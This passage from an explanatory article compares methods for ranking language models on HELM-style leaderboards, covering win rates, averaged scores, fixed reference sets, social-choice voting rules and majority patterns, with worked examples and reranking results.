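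All of this assumes that the scores share a sensible scale. Many papers give BLEU out of 100 instead of out of 1. With that one change, C would rank first in the example, although it came last on two of the three scenarios. The choice of scale decides the winner here:

| Method | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.333 | A |
| Mean score | 0.483 | 0.497 | 0.377 | B |
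| Mean score with BLEU out of 100 | 5.43 | 4.46 | 6.32 | C |
| Mean score after stretching each scenario to run from 0 to 1 | 0.598 | 0.611 | 0.333 | B |
| Mean percentage above or below the scenario's average | +5.4% | +2.3% | −7.7% | A |

The fourth method rescales the scores on each scenario so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This removes the problem of units but makes the result depend on which models are compared. Suppose a fourth model joins with scores of 0.45 on exact match, 0.50 on F1 and 0.14 on BLEU. It scores below A on all three, but its F1 score is the lowest of any model, so the F1 range widens and B's lead over A on F1 counts for less. A's average rises to 0.652 while B's stays at 0.611, which moves A ahead of B.

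The last row adapts the method that *InstructEval* uses to compare ways of writing prompts. The adapted method reflects how far one model leads another and removes the scores' units, but adding models also changes each scenario's average.

Fixed scales avoid this. For BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, experts decided which raw score on each task counts as poor (0) and which as excellent (100). *InstructEval* did not use this method because it would have needed thresholds for every combination of task, metric and model size. A leaderboard like HELM would need only one pair of thresholds per scenario, which is feasible, but the choice of thresholds would still affect the ranking, because each raw point on a scenario counts for more when the two thresholds are closer together.

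Scores in the same units can also have unequal influence on an average. In the example, the exact-match scores span 0.30 and the BLEU scores 0.06, so going from last to first on exact match adds five times as much to a model's average as doing the same on BLEU. Zhang and Hardt point out that if progress is easier on one task than on another, an average rewards work on the easier task more.

### How stable are averages?

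Averages are not affected by new models, but they have another kind of instability. Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that rank models by average score. They calculated what would happen if random labels replaced some of the correct answers in each task. If a share $\alpha$ of the labels stays intact, a model's score changes from $s$ to

$$\alpha s + (1 - \alpha)p$$

where $p$ is the score that any model would get on the random labels. Since $p$ is the same for every model, the order on the task stays the same, but the gaps between models shrink by the factor $\alpha$. The task therefore counts for less in the average.

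In the worked example, randomising 40% of the F1 scenario would cut B's lead there from 0.12 to 0.072. A's leads on the other two scenarios add up to 0.08, so A would take first place by mean score. The mean win rates would not change.

Zhang and Hardt searched for the mix of noise levels that changed each ranking most, allowing up to about 99% of a task's labels to be random. OpenLLM, a public leaderboard for open models, has six very different tasks and scored 0.82 for diversity. The noise reversed the order of 54% of its model pairs and moved one model about 85 places out of a possible 99. SuperGLUE, a set of eight similar language-understanding tasks, scored 0.13 for diversity. The noise reversed only 12% of its pairs, and the largest move was 9 places out of a possible 27.

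Diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that changed order and at 0.77 with the largest move. The charts also include three constructed benchmarks, two of them at the extremes of diversity. If the calculation includes these benchmarks, they would raise both correlations.

These figures describe the worst case, and nobody randomises 99% of a test. OpenLLM's results may also look worse because Zhang and Hardt used only its top 100 models out of thousands, and those models' averages were probably close together. But even when at least half of every task's labels stayed intact, one OpenLLM model could move about 45 places. Benchmark designers do choose each task's scale and difficulty, and changing either can have the same effect as noise. An average is therefore a poor remedy for instability when the tasks rank the models differently.

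### Win rates against a fixed set of models

A leaderboard can keep the win rate and still stop new models from changing the order of old ones. It has to choose a set of reference models once, and count wins only against them. If $R$ is the reference set and $|R|$ the number of models in it, the formula for a model outside the set becomes:

$$\mathrm{MWR}_R(m) = \frac{1}{K_m} \sum_{S} \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{j \in R} \mathbb{1}\big( x_S(m) > x_S(j) \big)$$

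A new model is not part of any other model's sum, so it cannot affect the other models' results. The order of two models still depends on which references the designers picked. For example, the earlier pair of models scored 10, 10, 10 and 12, 12, 8. Against a single reference with 9, 9, 9, the first gets 1.00 and the second 0.67. Against a single reference with 11, 11, 7, the first gets 0.33 and the second 1.00.

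Reference sets also go out of date. Once a model outscores every reference on every scenario, it gets 1.0, and so does any better model. Adding stronger references fixes this but can reorder the older models, so each reference set needs a version number.

HELM's own leaderboards have been close to fixed reference sets since HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. However, a current model would probably outscore nearly all the models on the older leaderboards, so its win rate there would be of little use for comparing it with other current models.

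Adding scenarios to a fixed set will become harder over time. Stanford CRFM warns that companies may withdraw models and that scenarios relying on outside services may break. A withdrawn model's published scores remain usable, but nobody can test the model on a new scenario.

### Other voting rules

The mean win rate is a form of the Borda count, so another voting rule can replace it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compared nine rules on several sets of AI results, including HELM's. Five of them always rank a *Condorcet winner* first if there is one, meaning a model that wins a majority of scenarios against each rival separately. In the worked example, the Condorcet winner is A, which outscores both B and C on two of the three scenarios.

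The rules differ when there is no such model, as in the earlier example where P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. The *Schulze method* resolves such a cycle by also counting indirect wins. It links each winner to the model it beats and looks for chains of such links between two models. A chain is as strong as its weakest link:

| Pair | Strongest chain in one direction | Strongest chain in the other |
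|---|---|---|
| P and Q | P beats Q: 6 | Q beats R, R beats P: 5 |
| Q and R | Q beats R: 7 | R beats P, P beats Q: 5 |
| P and R | P beats Q, Q beats R: 6 | R beats P: 5 |

The model with the stronger chain ranks higher, so the order is P, Q, R. P stays ahead of Q when model N joins, whereas under the mean win rate, adding N moved Q ahead of P. The Schulze ranking can still change when the set of models changes. If Q left the leaderboard, R would rank above P because R outscores P on five of the nine scenarios.

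The method does protect against near-copies. If two models are so alike that no other model scores between them, adding or removing one cannot change whether an unrelated model wins. In the example with scores of 10, 10, 10 and 12, 12, 8, the second model would stay first no matter how many models scoring 9, 9, 9 were added. But other developers' models often score between two sizes of the same model, so the guarantee may not apply to real model families.

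*Maximal lotteries*, the rule that Lanctot and colleagues prefer, gives each model a probability instead of a rank. It starts from the margin for each pair of models, which is the number of scenarios one model wins against the other minus the number it loses. It then finds probabilities such that a model drawn according to them has an average margin of at least zero against any rival. A model that beats every rival, called a Condorcet winner, gets a probability of 1. In the cycle, P gets 5/9, R gets 3/9 and Q gets 1/9. To produce a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues put every model with a probability above zero on the top level, then repeat the calculation for the rest.

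These rules lack a property of the mean win rate. If a model ranks first by mean win rate on a set of language scenarios and also on a separate set of reasoning scenarios, it ranks first on the two sets combined, provided no scores are missing. The Schulze method cannot guarantee this. No rule can guarantee both this property and first place for a Condorcet winner unless it involves chance. Maximal lotteries guarantees both because its result is a set of probabilities.

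### Reranking HELM with other rules

Lanctot and colleagues applied the nine rules to 37 models from HELM's core scenarios. The voters were eight metrics, such as accuracy, toxicity and efficiency, and each one ranked the models by HELM's own win rate. The test therefore compares ways of combining metrics, not ways of combining scenarios. Text-davinci-002 came first under six of the nine rules, but the places below it changed considerably:

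| Model | Borda count | Schulze method | Repeated maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| TNLG v2 (530B) | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| text-curie-001 | 4 | below 10 | 2 |
| Cohere Command beta (52.4B) | 9 | 3 | 5 |

The metric weights affected which model came first more than the voting rule did. When Lanctot and colleagues counted toxicity five times and bias and fairness three times each, YaLM came first under seven of the nine rules, although it had won fewer than a quarter of its accuracy comparisons in the 2022 paper. Whichever voting rule is used, someone still has to decide how much each metric should count.

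A second test used 39 individual scenarios as voters, and many models lacked scores on some of them. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 was the Condorcet winner but was not in the top ten under the Borda count, probably because of missing results, since it reached the top five on only seven scenarios. Lanctot and colleagues added up Borda points instead of averaging them, so a model got no points for a scenario it had not taken. HELM's mean win rate averages over only the scenarios a model has taken, so it would have been much more favorable to this model. Neither the Condorcet nor the Borda result is a fair comparison when one model has taken far fewer tests.

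*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for ranking models when some results are missing. It gives each model a rating and adjusts the ratings until the ranking contradicts as few head-to-head results as possible. In a simulated tournament, the method came closer to the true ranking than the alternatives when at least 59% of the data was missing. HELM's 2022 core results lacked only about 4% of their scores, so there is little reason to use the method on them.

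### When simple majorities are enough

The simplest rule is to rank one model above another if it wins more of their direct comparisons. A third model cannot affect that result, but the results may form a cycle. The patterns that Gordienko and colleagues identified in *Beyond Arrow* (February 2026) rule this out. There are three, with the metrics for one dataset as the voters:

- *Single-peaked:* the models fit on one line, such as from smallest to largest, and each metric has a favourite point on it. Models rank lower on that metric the further they are from this point in either direction.
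- *Group-separable:* any three or more models split into two groups, and each metric ranks the whole of one group above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better.
- *Distance-restricted to degree 1:* any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

If one of these patterns holds, majority comparisons give a complete ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions except universality. For the first two patterns, this result also requires an odd number of metrics. The proofs for those two were published in the 1940s and 1960s, and the paper's contribution is to apply them to benchmarks and test how often the patterns occur.

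The MMLU subject human aging fits the first pattern. GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, and GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. But GPT-4 beat each of the other two models on two of the three metrics.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on HELM's 57 MMLU subjects. At least one pattern held on every subject in 46.5% of the combinations. When all the metrics measured accuracy, the single-peaked pattern held on every subject in 99% of cases, which is unsurprising because the four accuracy metrics are versions of exact match that differ only in how strictly they compare the text. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the single-peaked pattern held in 40% of individual cases, although majorities still gave a consistent ranking in 81%.

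These results do not establish that majorities would work for HELM's main ranking. Each scenario would count as one vote there, and scenarios differ from one another more than versions of exact match do. The leaderboard also has dozens of models. With an even number of scenarios, such as 16, two models can tie.

A reader can check for cycles directly by counting which model in each pair wins on most scenarios. If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats all the others. If no model does, they recommend a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Only four datasets fitted one of the three patterns, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. Another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

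### What later HELM leaderboards use

HELM's developers have used both main ranking methods. Liang and colleagues chose the mean win rate for HELM Lite because its scores are measured in different units. VHELM, a 2024 leaderboard for models that take images as well as text, also uses the mean win rate.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, November 2024) and *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, December 2025) both rank models by mean score. *HELM Safety* tested 24 models on five safety benchmarks and put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less risk. *HELM Arabic* used seven benchmarks, mostly question answering. Neither announcement gives a reason for using the mean. The objection to averaging different units is weaker for both, because their scores are more alike than BLEU and exact match.

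A mean score also suits safety testing because the size of a failure matters. Kaiyom and colleagues compared nine models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with and without text designed to get past the models' safeguards. The added text lowered scores by 25.9% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 0.981 to 0.879 but was the highest both times, so its win rate among the nine would have been 1.0 in both tests.

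### Which method fits which question

| Question | Suitable method | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model most often outscores the others on a varied set of tests? | Mean win rate | The leaderboard version and the range of each model's rank |
| How large is the difference, or how much have models improved? | Mean score on fixed scales | The scale and weight of each scenario |
| How does a new model compare with a known group? | Win rate against fixed references | The names of the reference models |
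| Does one model beat each of the others? | Majority comparisons, or the Schulze method if there is a cycle | The number of wins for each pair |
| Which model is best for one particular job? | The score on the closest scenario | The metric and the prompt |

Computing both the mean win rate and the mean score takes little extra work once the table of scores exists. When the two rank models differently, the individual scores usually show why. For A and B, the reason is B's lead of 0.12 on F1. B is the better choice for that kind of question answering, but A is better for someone who will mostly use the model for the other two tasks.
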